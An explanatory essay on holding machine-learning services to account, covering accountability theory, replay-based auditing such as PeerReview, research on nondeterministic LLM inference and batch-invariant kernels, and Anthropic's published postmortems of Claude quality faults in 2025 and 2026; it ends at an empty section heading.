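# Accountability, opacity and probabilistic behaviour in distributed services built on machine learning

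## What it takes to hold a distributed service to account, and what learned models change

Several connected computers or programs, often controlled by different organisations, work together to produce a distributed service. Examples include email and the system that turns web addresses into machine addresses. Many such services now contain learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. They include deep neural networks, such as the language models behind chatbots. Many organisations use learned models they did not make. A developer trains the model, a provider runs it for customers, and a deployer builds it into a product or uses it to make decisions. The developer and provider are often the same company. The deployer's software sends each request to an endpoint, the network address of the hosted model, and receives an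 output. Running a trained model is called inference.

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) mentions exam-proctoring software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition and that a vendor sells to universities. If such software wrongly flagged a student, it would not be obvious whether the university, the vendor or the cloud company that rents out the recognition should answer for the mistake, or how anyone would establish that there had been one.

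"Accountability" is the usual word for what that student lacks. The political scientist Mark Bovens distinguishes two senses of it in *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010). As a virtue, accountability is a quality people praise in an official or organisation, something close to openness, fairness and responsiveness. Its standards vary with role, period and political outlook, and the word is easy to use without explaining it. Bovens cites a count showing that 50 to 70 bills in each two-year term of the US Congress between 2001 and 2006 had "accountability" in the title, but most hardly used the word again.

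Accountability, as a mechanism, is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an auditor, a parliament or a superior. The actor must report its conduct to the forum and justify it. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, because without it the actor is merely handing over information, though some scholars think that reporting and debate are enough. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because the latter would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot impose formal penalties but still get people redress.

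For services built on learned models, it is more useful to treat accountability as a mechanism. Cobbe and colleagues also take this approach, and point out that engineers trying to build "accountable AI" often equate accountability with some technical function. The company that runs a model, unlike the model itself, can lose a contract or pay damages.

### PeerReview and the deterministic node

Computer scientists had a working version of this mechanism for ordinary software by 2007. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for networks whose machines belong to parties that may not trust one another. Each machine, or node, has a set of other nodes as its witnesses, which fill the role of Bovens's forum.

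Suppose every server in a simple network has 10 units of storage to lend. A server should grant a client's request only if it has enough left, and the client later releases what it borrowed. If a server grants 8 units to one client and 5 to another before either has released anything, each reply is proper on its own, and the fault appears only when someone compares the two.

To make that possible, PeerReview has every node sign its messages with a cryptographic key that no other node can imitate. The receiver sends back a signed acknowledgement, so neither side can later deny the exchange. Each node also keeps a log of everything that went in and out, and links the entries with a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. The fingerprint of entry *k* is

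h(k) = H( h(k−1) ‖ s(k) ‖ t(k) ‖ H(c(k)) )

where s is the entry's sequence number, t its type, c its content, and ‖ means "joined to". Because each fingerprint includes the one before it, a change to an old entry alters every later fingerprint, and the node has already given signed copies of those to others. A node might try to keep two logs, one to show each client. The witnesses pool the signed fingerprints they have collected and demand a single log that contains them all.

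A witness checks a node by replay, which means running a recorded computation again to check the recorded result. The witness fetches the node's log, starts a trusted copy of the software (the reference implementation) from a saved snapshot, feeds in the recorded inputs and compares the outputs with those in the log. If they differ, the node is faulty, and the witness has evidence that any third party can check. A node that only fails to respond is "suspected" until it does, since the network may have caused the failure.

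PeerReview guarantees that no correct node is ever exposed. It also guarantees that, if each node is either correct or has at least one correct witness, every fault that affects a correct node eventually leads to the exposure or lasting suspicion of the faulty node or an accomplice. Haeberlen and colleagues tested it on a peer-to-peer email system in which three nodes censored a stored object by replying that it did not exist, and their first false reply exposed them. In a streaming network, a node that refused to pass content on was exposed and the others stopped sending it anything, which is a consequence in Bovens's sense. File servers with two witnesses each fell to about a third of their normal throughput, because every server also had to replay the work of two others.

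All this depends on the paper's first assumption, that a correct node is deterministic. Given the same starting state and inputs, it must produce the same outputs and finish in the same state. Otherwise, a mismatch on replay would not prove a fault. Real programs violate this condition in small ways, so the team tracked down each source of variation and controlled it. If a program uses random numbers, the snapshot includes the seed used to generate them. If it reads a clock, the log records the time of each event, and if several jobs run at once, the log records the order in which they finished. One Linux file system placed its data partly at random, and the team had to write a 467-line kernel patch to stop it.

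Fault-tolerant replication has the same requirement. To survive faults and attacks, designers run one service on several machines and accept the answer that enough of them give. *Non-determinism in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Replication* (Cachin, Schubert and Vukolić, 2016) explains that this traditionally works only for deterministic programs, since the machines' states would otherwise diverge, and describes the usual ways round this limit. A leader can make every random choice and have the other machines check it. In the paper's own protocol, Sieve, all the machines run an operation and then compare results, discarding a few stray values or, if too many disagree, the whole operation. Sieve is designed for programs that diverge now and then, so it would discard nearly every operation of a chatbot that words its answer differently each time.

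PeerReview has another limit, unrelated to randomness. It defines a fault as a departure from the protocol, so its audits don't detect behaviour that follows the protocol's rules but defeats its purpose. For example, if a storage-sharing network lets users declare any contribution they like, a user who declares zero can freeload without committing a fault. Audits can also miss false inputs. If a weather station reports a light breeze as a gale, replaying its log may reveal no fault.

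### What a learned model does to each part

Signatures and logs work as before when a node contains a learned model. A provider can sign each request and answer, and a hash chain will reveal any later edit. But a witness will have trouble judging what the log contains.

PeerReview doesn't need a written specification because a trusted copy of the program serves as one. The only program that does what a learned model does is the model itself. Running a request through a second copy can help show that the provider used the model it promised, but not that the answer was right, because the copy repeats the original's mistakes. The freeloader problem, which was a corner case for file storage, is therefore the normal case for learned models.

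An independent standard would have to state the correct answer for every possible input, and people train models largely for tasks where nobody can write that down. The computer scientist Jeannette Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, sets out the difficulty in the language of formal verification, the practice of proving that a program has some property. The classical task is to show that

M ⊨ P

meaning that program M satisfies property P, typically for all inputs. With a learned model Wing adds a term for the data:

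D, M ⊨ P

A model is expected to work only on the kind of data it will meet in use. Anyone who wants to prove that it does must first describe data that nobody has seen yet, and the description is likely to rest on the same assumptions used to build the model. Wing suggests research directions for avoiding this circularity, such as checking the description with separate statistical tools, or starting with a description small enough to inspect by hand and refining it. Wing adds that some desired properties, such as transparency, may be impossible to define formally.

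The witness may also have no copy of the model to run. Haeberlen and colleagues imagined that the clients of a web service could act as its witnesses, but clients of a hosted model typically have no access to the model, which is often the provider's most valuable asset. Even if the witness has a copy, a mismatch on replay no longer proves a fault, because the same model can give different answers to the same request.

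Even when everyone agrees that a neural network gave a wrong answer, it has no faulty line of code for an engineer to look for, as ordinary software would. A machine produced the network, and Wing compares it, crudely by her own account, to a tangle of if-then-else statements that a human would be unlikely to write. People can inspect every number in it and still not know why it gave one answer rather than another.

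PeerReview assumes that the witness knows what software the node is supposed to run. But providers of hosted models update them regularly, and Cobbe and colleagues note that service agreements commonly let providers change, withdraw or cancel a service at will. A deployer who complains in June about an answer from March may find that the March model is no longer available to test.

### Three meanings of "probabilistic"

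People often sum up these difficulties by calling learned models probabilistic. The word covers three separate facts that need different remedies.

A model may be correct only some of the time. An image classifier that is right in 97 cases out of 100 can still be deterministic, making the same mistake whenever it is given the same picture. PeerReview would replay the classifier and detect no fault, because the replayed output would match the original.

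A model's output may also involve deliberate random sampling. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every candidate. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks among them; at zero, it always picks the most probable. PeerReview's solution to this kind of randomness also works here: if the service records the seed and the settings, a replay can make the same draws.

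Numerical instability is harder to deal with, because recording a seed doesn't prevent it. Computers round their arithmetic, so small differences in how a machine groups or orders a calculation can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks, even at temperature zero.

Sampling and numerical instability are forms of nondeterminism, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs, but a steady error rate is not. A provider could remove all nondeterminism, satisfy PeerReview's condition, and still supply a model that is wrong 3% of the time. Replaying one of those errors would confirm that the model gives that wrong answer.

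A small calculation shows what an error rate does to the assignment of fault. Suppose that an insurer passes each claim through three models from three suppliers: one reads the scanned form, one sorts the claim, one drafts the decision. Each is right 97% of the time, their errors are independent, and the final result is right only if all three are. The whole service is then right at a rate of

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.913

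or about 91%. Nearly 9 claims in 100 go wrong while every supplier delivers exactly what it promised. A customer holding one wrong decision has therefore proved no breach by anybody. Nor does the wrong decision itself indicate where to look, since in nearly all the failures exactly one model has erred, and each of the three is equally likely to be the one.

The assumption that the three models fail independently is only a convenience. The service would be right 97% of the time if they always failed on the same claims, and 91% if they never did. The 97% accuracy figure for each model is more doubtful. Cobbe and colleagues warn that statistical guarantees may not hold for combined systems. For example, a supplier who tested a sorting model on cleanly typed claims has learned little about how it handles the garbled output of a form reader.

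To prove a breach, then, someone has to measure a rate. Say one supplier's model has slipped from 97% to 95%. An auditor wants a test that raises a false alarm about a healthy model only 5% of the time and catches the slipped one 80% of the time. For a one-sided test, the standard normal values that go with those two figures are 1.645 and 0.842, and the usual approximation for the number of requests is

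n = [ (1.645 × √(0.97 × 0.03) + 0.842 × √(0.95 × 0.05)) ÷ (0.97 − 0.95) ]²

n = [ (0.2806 + 0.1835) ÷ 0.02 ]² ≈ 539

The auditor therefore needs roughly 540 requests to that one model, each with an independently established correct answer. In 540 answers, a healthy model makes about 16 errors and the slipped one about 27, and the alarm goes off at around 23. An auditor who sees only the service's final decisions has to detect a fall in accuracy from 91.3% to 89.4%, which takes about 1,480 labelled cases and still doesn't show which supplier was responsible. If no one fixed the model's 97% baseline accuracy in advance and the auditor must estimate it from older records, testing the single model takes nearly 1,200 labelled requests from before the change and as many again from after it.

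A large company can do this. A deployer with ten requests a day would need almost two months to collect 540, by which time the provider may have changed the model again, and a person with one rejected claim will never have that many. The people hurt most by wrong answers are poorly placed to show that something is wrong, which is a good reason to have a forum that can gather cases from many of them.

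### Opacity, excuses and many hands

A model is opaque when a person affected by its result, or responsible for it, cannot find out why the model gave it. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguishes three kinds of opacity, which come from intentional secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the characteristics of learning algorithms and the scale at which they have to run to be useful. Burrell argues that knowing which kind is present helps to determine what could prevent harm. A court can order a secretive company to disclose how its model works, and an affected person without technical knowledge can hire an expert, but neither step helps much when a network's own developers cannot explain it. None of the three kinds determines whether a party that relied on the model has an excuse.

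A hosted service can combine several kinds of opacity. The deployer meets secrecy first, because the provider keeps the model. If the provider disclosed it, many deployers would lack the skill to examine it, and those with the skill would still have to make sense of millions or billions of numbers. This is one reason to be wary of a provider who cites complexity when the obstacle the deployer has met is a trade secret.

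Such excuses predate deep learning. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers. The first is many hands, the difficulty of holding any one party responsible for an outcome to which many contributed. The second is "bugs", errors that programmers treat as a natural hazard that is no one's fault. The third is the computer as scapegoat, where people blame the machine and stop looking for a person. Nissenbaum likened this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The fourth is ownership without liability, where the industry claims strong property rights in its software but disclaims responsibility for what the software does.

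*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss, Laufer and Nissenbaum, 2022) revisits the four barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum described in 1996 and finds that machine learning has raised all of them. The most interesting change is to "bugs". In 1996, a company that dismissed an error as a bug could be accused of dodging blame. With learned models that excuse is more plausible, because misclassification and nondeterminism are inherent in the method, and many experts would call them features.

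The paper's example is a hypothetical vision system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy in tests. If the system performs as promised, its developers can say that any given missed tumour was an expected error. If it performs much worse, they can call that a bug, when the cause may have been negligence or a change in the patients. They can also blame a missed tumour on bad luck in training, because just changing the order of a tumour detector's training examples can produce models that perform surprisingly differently.

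Developers are right that no supplier could honestly promise perfection, and that someone who buys a model with 97% accuracy also accepts a 3% error rate. But Cooper and colleagues observe that an error margin results from human decisions, although it is easy to treat as a fixed property of the system. Somebody decided that 97% was good enough for this use, chose the data behind the figure, and either arranged for a person to catch the errors or did not. A forum can ask about all of those decisions even when it cannot interpret a single output. Cooper and colleagues also give a counterexample to the idea that statistical harm is nobody's fault. Researchers could have dismissed discriminatory models as an unavoidable effect of biased data, but much of the field came to expect developers to find and correct the unfairness.

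Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for harms where blame cannot be assigned. Under this rule, the party best placed to prevent a harm compensates the victim, and nobody has to prove fault. Someone with one rejected claim would then not need the 540 labelled requests. The law would still need to define which errors count as harms and which party is best placed to prevent them.

The answer to that last question depends on who is in the chain, and this is the part of the problem of many hands that has changed most. Nissenbaum had in mind a vendor that combined the work of teams of programmers with borrowed software libraries into a finished product. Cooper and colleagues add the pre-trained model, itself the work of many hands, which others adapt and build into other systems. They regard tracing harm through these layers as a solvable technical challenge. Cobbe and colleagues are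 less hopeful, because with hosted services no one hands over a finished component. In what they call an algorithmic supply chain, each company keeps control of its own part and sells access to it, and the parts produce the result together as data flows between them.

Such a chain can also change from one request to the next. If a camera service detects a face, it may call a second company's service to identify it and, depending on the result, a third to raise an alert. If it detects no face, it calls neither. Control is also uneven. A customer may depend on a large provider for its whole product, while the provider hardly depends on any one customer, so the customer has little power to demand records or better terms.

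Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a participant cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with, but little past that. The provider knows how it trained and tested the model but often not what customers use it for, while the deployer knows the use but seldom the training. Assessing a risk takes both kinds of knowledge, and in many chains no participant has both, so Cobbe and colleagues doubt that the risk assessments much AI regulation relies on can work there. That seems right for a small deployer that accepts a standard contract, but less so for a hospital group or a bank with the bargaining power to demand test results.

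PeerReview avoids most of this problem by assuming a network in which a function assigns witnesses to every node and each node has a key tied to its identity. A supply chain has no such register, and the proposals for helping companies see further along the chain extend their view only a little. Checks on customers' identity and purpose, like those banks carry out, would tell a provider about the next company along and perhaps the one after. Tracking data as it moves between companies could reach further, if the companies agreed to it. A company that does not know who may call it to account also does not know which records to keep, or in what form, so its limited view of the chain affects what evidence survives.

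## An experiment on why the same request gets different answers

In September 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured how much numerical instability alone can change a language model's answers. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large language model that anyone can download. They set the temperature to zero and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. They got 80 different answers, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

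All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At token 103, where the birthplace began, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 can account for at most 8 of the 80 versions, so the other 992 must have split into at least 72 versions later. The team then replaced some of the server's arithmetic routines without changing the model or prompt, and all 1,000 answers came out identical.

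Queens is part of New York City, so neither birthplace is wrong. But no full answer came up more than 78 times in 1,000. A PeerReview witness that replayed one of these requests would have found a mismatch at least 92% of the time and exposed a correct server as faulty.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. He's example uses 1e20, which is a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

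(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

The exact value of 0.1 + 1e20 has 22 digits. The usual format keeps about 16, so in the first line the 0.1 is lost to rounding before the subtraction. In the second line the two large numbers cancel first and the 0.1 remains. He also took eight numbers that should add up to zero, summed them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all very close to zero.

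Running a language model mostly means adding up long lists of products. Language models usually run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that are efficient only when they do many calculations at once, so a server groups the requests in progress into a batch. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up their sums differently for small and large batches, so the order of addition depends on how many requests the server is handling.

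Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with a chip that has two processors and a request that needs the sum of four numbers. If the request is alone, one processor would sit idle, so the kernel gives each processor half the sum. If there are four requests in the batch, each processor has enough to do and adds up whole rows from left to right. Suppose the numbers are 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and the computer keeps three significant digits:

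alone: (100 + 0.4) + (0.4 + 0.4) → 100 + 0.8 → 101

in a batch of four: ((100 + 0.4) + 0.4) + 0.4 → 100

The exact sum is 101.2. The request contained the same numbers both times, but its total changed because three other customers were using the service.

Such differences matter when they reach the scores from which the software picks a token. The model gives each candidate token *i* a score, or logit, *l*, and the token's probability is

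p(i) = e^l(i) ÷ Σ e^l(j)

where the sum runs over all candidates. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is therefore *e* raised to the difference between their logits. Many models run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, in which values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. For logits in that range, a single rounding step changes the ratio by a factor of e^0.125, or about 1.133. If the leading token is ahead by less than that, one step can put the other token in front.

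*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs that diverged at a choice between "know" and "have". The first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The ratio of the two probabilities in the first run, 1.133, is consistent with the words' scores differing by exactly one rounding step, a gap that closed in the second run.

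Each token depends on the ones before it, so one changed token can alter the rest of the answer. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a Llama model one at a time, then again at six requests a second. The two answers to a request typically matched for the first few hundred tokens. After the first difference, most pairs had almost no further stretch of matching text.

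Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found significant variation for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less for those near 0 or 1. They suggest that the token probabilities from a single run might be enough to estimate how easily an answer could have been different.

### Why parallel threads are mostly not to blame

Before this experiment, engineers usually blamed the GPU's parallel processing. A GPU runs many threads at once, and they thought it added the threads' partial results in whatever order they finished. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a note on the work, the software developer Willison (2025) admits to having believed this "like many others". Yuan and colleagues give the same explanation, and He quotes their passage as an example of the error.

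Such races do happen when a program uses an operation called an atomic add, but He points out that running a language model normally involves none. To show this, He multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits each time. He then computed one row of a matrix product by itself and again as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results differed by as much as 1,669, in sums of 4,096 products that could each be as large as a million. Repeating either calculation gave the same result, so the variation comes from which one the server performs. Servers that use other kinds of processor have the same problem.

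The server as a whole is deterministic, since the same requests grouped in the same way would produce the same answers. A provider that logged all its traffic and how the server batched it could therefore, in principle, replay any request. A customer who logs only their own requests could not, because the answers also depend on other customers' requests. The provider's log might not have to be perfect, because the tests in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) show that several batch sizes can share one order of addition and give identical outputs.

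The older explanation may still hold in some cases. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) sent prompts to an NVIDIA H100 GPU one at a time, so that no other request could interfere, and in one set-up got three different answers in three runs. At token 280, a logit had moved from 24.625 to 24.5, a single BF16 step, and two tokens had swapped places in the ranking. The variation stopped when the team excluded one library's attention kernel and a reduced-precision setting. They did not establish which operation inside the kernel was responsible, so a race between threads remains possible.

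In mixture-of-experts models, an answer may also depend on other customers' requests for a reason unrelated to rounding. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Some systems limit how many tokens an expert can take from one batch. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) note in *DiFR* that which experts process a token can then depend on the other requests in the batch. Fixing the order of addition would not remove this dependence, because the model would be doing a different calculation. However, Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, and new arithmetic routines alone made its 1,000 answers identical, so competition for experts evidently played no part in that experiment.

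### How often the decision changes

A change in wording is harmless if the final answer stays the same. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, measured how often each changed when they sent 1,319 school mathematics problems to two models at temperature zero under three levels of load: 8 problems at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. With standard settings, a Qwen model's text changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33. A larger Llama model's text changed on 484 problems and its final answer on 16.

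Overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% for the Qwen model and between 94.6% and 94.9% for the Llama model, because about as many answers became wrong as became right. An auditor who compared only these totals would have found nothing unusual, even though 2.5% of the Qwen model's final answers depended on how busy the server was. If those answers had been decisions about people's applications, some outcomes would have depended on when the person applied.

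Qi and colleagues found a similar effect when a model's output triggers actions in other software. They gave a model 188 queries that required it to choose a function, such as one that books or looks something up, and fill in its arguments. Changing the other requests in the batch changed the function call for two queries (about 1%), which is too few to give a reliable rate.

Yuan and colleagues report much larger swings. They ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For a small reasoning model on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the standard deviation across the set-ups was about 9 percentage points for accuracy and about 9,000 tokens for answer length. The accuracy figure is large partly because the competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth over 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard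 deviation of the same model's accuracy was only about 1 point. Reasoning models also write very long answers, so near-ties have more chances to occur. These figures overstate what a customer of one stable service would see, because the hardware changed as well as the batch size. When the team switched to 32-bit numbers, which are rounded much more finely, the variation on the AIME disappeared.

### Batch-invariant computation and its cost

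He fixed this by writing kernels that add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This is called batch-invariant computation. Three operations needed new kernels: a normalisation step, matrix multiplication, and attention, in which the model combines information from earlier tokens.

Attention was the hardest, because the list of earlier tokens can be long and the hardware has to split it into pieces to work quickly. Standard software decides how many pieces it needs and divides the list evenly, so 1,000 entries might become four pieces of 250, or a different number when the server is busier. He fixed the size of the pieces instead. With a size of 256, the same 1,000 entries always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

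The method is slower, because a kernel that must always work in one order cannot use the fastest order for each batch. The developers of SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source programs for serving models, nevertheless adopted it. SGLang's first version came within weeks, but did not yet work for mixture-of-experts models. In *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, recommended the method mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Later researchers measured the slowdown on larger models and under heavier traffic, and proposed faster designs.

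| Method | Measured by | Cost compared with standard settings |
|---|---|---|
| He's kernels in vLLM | Thinking Machines Lab | 42 seconds for a job that took 26 |
| SGLang's first deterministic mode | LMSYS | 34% slower on average |
| SGLang's and vLLM's modes, late 2026 | Xin and colleagues | 1.67 to 10.3 times the time per token |
| vLLM's mode, late 2026 | Qi and colleagues | more than twice the time |
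| BlockLock-Rows in vLLM | Qi and colleagues | 5% to 7% more time |
| Detent | Xin and colleagues | 1.04 to 1.17 times the time per token |

These figures come from different models and workloads, so they do not show that deterministic serving became slower over time. The most extreme slowdowns in Xin and colleagues' tests came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. When each system had a load it could handle, the existing modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent in the reported cases.

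Detent keeps the fast kernels, many of which are already batch-invariant, and fixes only the values that make the software switch between them. BlockLock-Rows puts every request in a fixed-width slot in a fixed-size batch, so the kernels always receive inputs of the same shape. LLM-42, by Gond and colleagues, generates tokens the fast way, recomputes them in fixed-size groups before releasing them, and goes back to the last matching token if it finds a difference. More than half of requests never need this last step, and requests that don't need determinism skip the check.

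Support for the original method has also widened. SGLang's documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, now includes a mixture-of-experts example. vLLM at first required NVIDIA's newest data-centre chips, but by late 2026 its *Batch Invariance* listed older NVIDIA chips and some from AMD and Intel. The feature was still in beta. In both programs the mode is off by default and only whoever starts the server can turn it on, so a deployer renting a hosted model cannot choose it.

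Deterministic inference can slow a server down, which has given providers a reason to leave it off. In Gond and colleagues' test, a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use slower kernels, and output fell to about 415 tokens a second. They suggest this slowdown may be why people have largely used deterministic inference only for debugging and verification.

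That reason is weaker if the newer results hold up in commercial use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a minimal loss of performance from the batch-invariant kernels that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built for its own model. Detent's speed depends on tuning it to the expected traffic, and in the worst case the settings for one kind of traffic took more than four times as long on another. Still, a provider can no longer present variation between answers to identical requests as inherent to language models. It is now a choice, like the size of an error margin, because someone decides whether removing it is worth the money.

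### What exact replay can settle

If a provider runs a deterministic mode and keeps the prompt, settings and software version for each request, an investigator with the same set-up can rerun a disputed request and expect the same output, bit for bit. In SGLang this also works above temperature zero if the provider records the request's seed. A mismatch then means that the provider used another model, someone altered the record, or the software or hardware changed or failed.

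Exact replay also lets an investigator test one factor at a time. If an insurer's model rejected a claim, the investigator can remove the claimant's postcode from the prompt and run it again. If the decision changes, the edit caused the change, rather than other traffic on the server. On an ordinary server, the investigator would have to run both versions many times to separate the postcode's effect from the noise.

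Reproducible answers can still be wrong. In Xin and colleagues' test, the Qwen model running in SGLang's deterministic mode got 84 of the 1,319 problems wrong, in the same words at every level of load. Replaying a request also doesn't explain why the model gave one token a higher probability than another, and a deterministic system can make a near-tie look like a firm conclusion. An applicant whose result would have changed under heavier load now gets the same rejection every time. An investigator can still spot such cases if the provider has kept the token probabilities.

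The record has to include the whole input, part of which the customer may never see. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that one Llama model's standard template inserts the current date into the prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, the new date changed the prompts of otherwise identical requests, and for a while the resulting differences looked like a hardware effect.

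Hardware also causes real differences. Different generations of GPU use different kernels and round differently inside their matrix units, in ways the manufacturer does not document. Zhao and colleagues exclude other hardware, kernel versions and number formats from their guarantee, and Xin and colleagues limit theirs to one deployment with one set of tuned values. The team that found the date problem wrote kernels that produced bit-identical results on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, but only for a model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. Karvonen and colleagues expect that anyone comparing providers with different equipment will still need statistical checks that tolerate some numerical noise. To replay a year-old decision exactly, the provider would have to keep the old software and working hardware of the same kind, along with the model.

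## Two investigations at Anthropic into why Claude's answers got worse

A customer who thinks a hosted model has started giving worse answers can seldom replay old requests, and mostly has to wait for the provider to find out whether anything changed. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models and runs them for customers, has published two detailed accounts of investigating such complaints, *A postmortem of three recent issues* in September 2025 and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* in April 2026. Both times the users turned out to be right, and Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. Anthropic wrote both accounts itself, and outsiders cannot check its traffic figures.

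### Three overlapping faults in August 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. Customers reach it through Anthropic's own Claude API or through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Anthropic wants answers of the same quality everywhere, so its engineers have to check any change to the service on every combination of chip and platform.

On 5 August 2025, the software that assigns requests to servers began sending about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to the wrong machines. Those machines were set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once, and they gave worse answers to ordinary requests. On 29 August, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing unintentionally sent many more short requests to them. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong machines.

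The share of people affected was larger. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Even a low rate adds up for someone who sends many requests. If each request has an independent 0.8% chance of going astray, the chance that a user who sends 45 of them hits the wrong server at least once is

1 − 0.992^45 ≈ 0.30

The errors were not independent, because the routing was "sticky". Once the wrong kind of server had handled a user's request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too. Some users therefore had a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. Misrouting also differed by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

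On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured the TPU servers behind its API. An optimisation meant to speed them up occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Answers to English questions could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The problem affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. By then engineers had also introduced a fault in the code that selects each token.

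### How the most probable token went missing

Before Claude's servers pick a token at random, they discard the unlikely candidates to prevent nonsensical output. This method, called top-p sampling, adds tokens in order from the most probable until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and drops the rest. The models are too large for one chip, so on TPUs the probabilities are spread over tens of chips or more, and the chips have to coordinate to rank them.

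In December 2024, engineers had found that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, when they should always choose it. The model calculated probabilities in the 16-bit BF16 format, but part of the TPU works natively with 32-bit numbers. To save time, the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) converted some operations to 32 bits. The token was dropped because this mismatch in precision gave slightly different numbers to operations that should have agreed on the most probable token.

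As a simplified example, suppose the leading token has a score of 20.05. One step works in 32 bits and records 20.05 as the highest score. The next step rounds every score to BF16, which turns 20.05 into 20.0, and keeps only tokens whose scores reach the recorded maximum. The leading token's score is now below that maximum, so this step discards it.

The engineers added a workaround for the temperature-zero case. In August 2025 they rewrote the token-selection code to fix the mismatch itself, and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a different bug, in the approximate search the servers used to find the top tokens quickly. This search was supposed to risk mistakes only among the least likely tokens, where they hardly matter. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could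 leave out the most probable token.

The same prompt could therefore work on one request and fail on the next, much like the rounding differences in the Feynman experiment but with worse results. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed the change on Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports consistent with the bug. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution.

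### Three product changes in spring 2026

The faults of 2026 were in Claude Code and two related products. According to Anthropic, the API was unaffected and the models themselves did not cause the faults. Claude Code lets a model read, edit and run a user's code. With each request, it sends the model standing instructions (the system prompt), the session history and settings, so a change to any of these can make the same model perform worse.

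One setting, reasoning effort, affects how long the model works through a problem before it answers. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because at high effort Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the screen seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and slightly less capable. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog box and let users switch back, but most kept medium. After complaints, it restored high effort on 7 April and called the lower default "the wrong tradeoff".

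A bug introduced on 26 March did more obvious damage. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the session history, so that later responses can reflect the reasons for each edit. Anthropic's servers also cache recent prompts, which makes the next request cheaper, and clear them after a period of inactivity. A user who came back after more than an hour would have to pay for the whole history to be processed again, so the engineers decided to delete old reasoning once at that point. The bug made the program delete it on every later turn instead. With only its latest block of reasoning, the model repeated itself and made odd choices. The deletions also kept invalidating the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

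On 16 April Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tended to write more than its predecessor, and added a length limit to the system prompt. The limit was 25 words between tool calls (requests to other software) and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the change internally for several weeks and found no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt to see what each did and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April.

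### Why the causes took weeks to find

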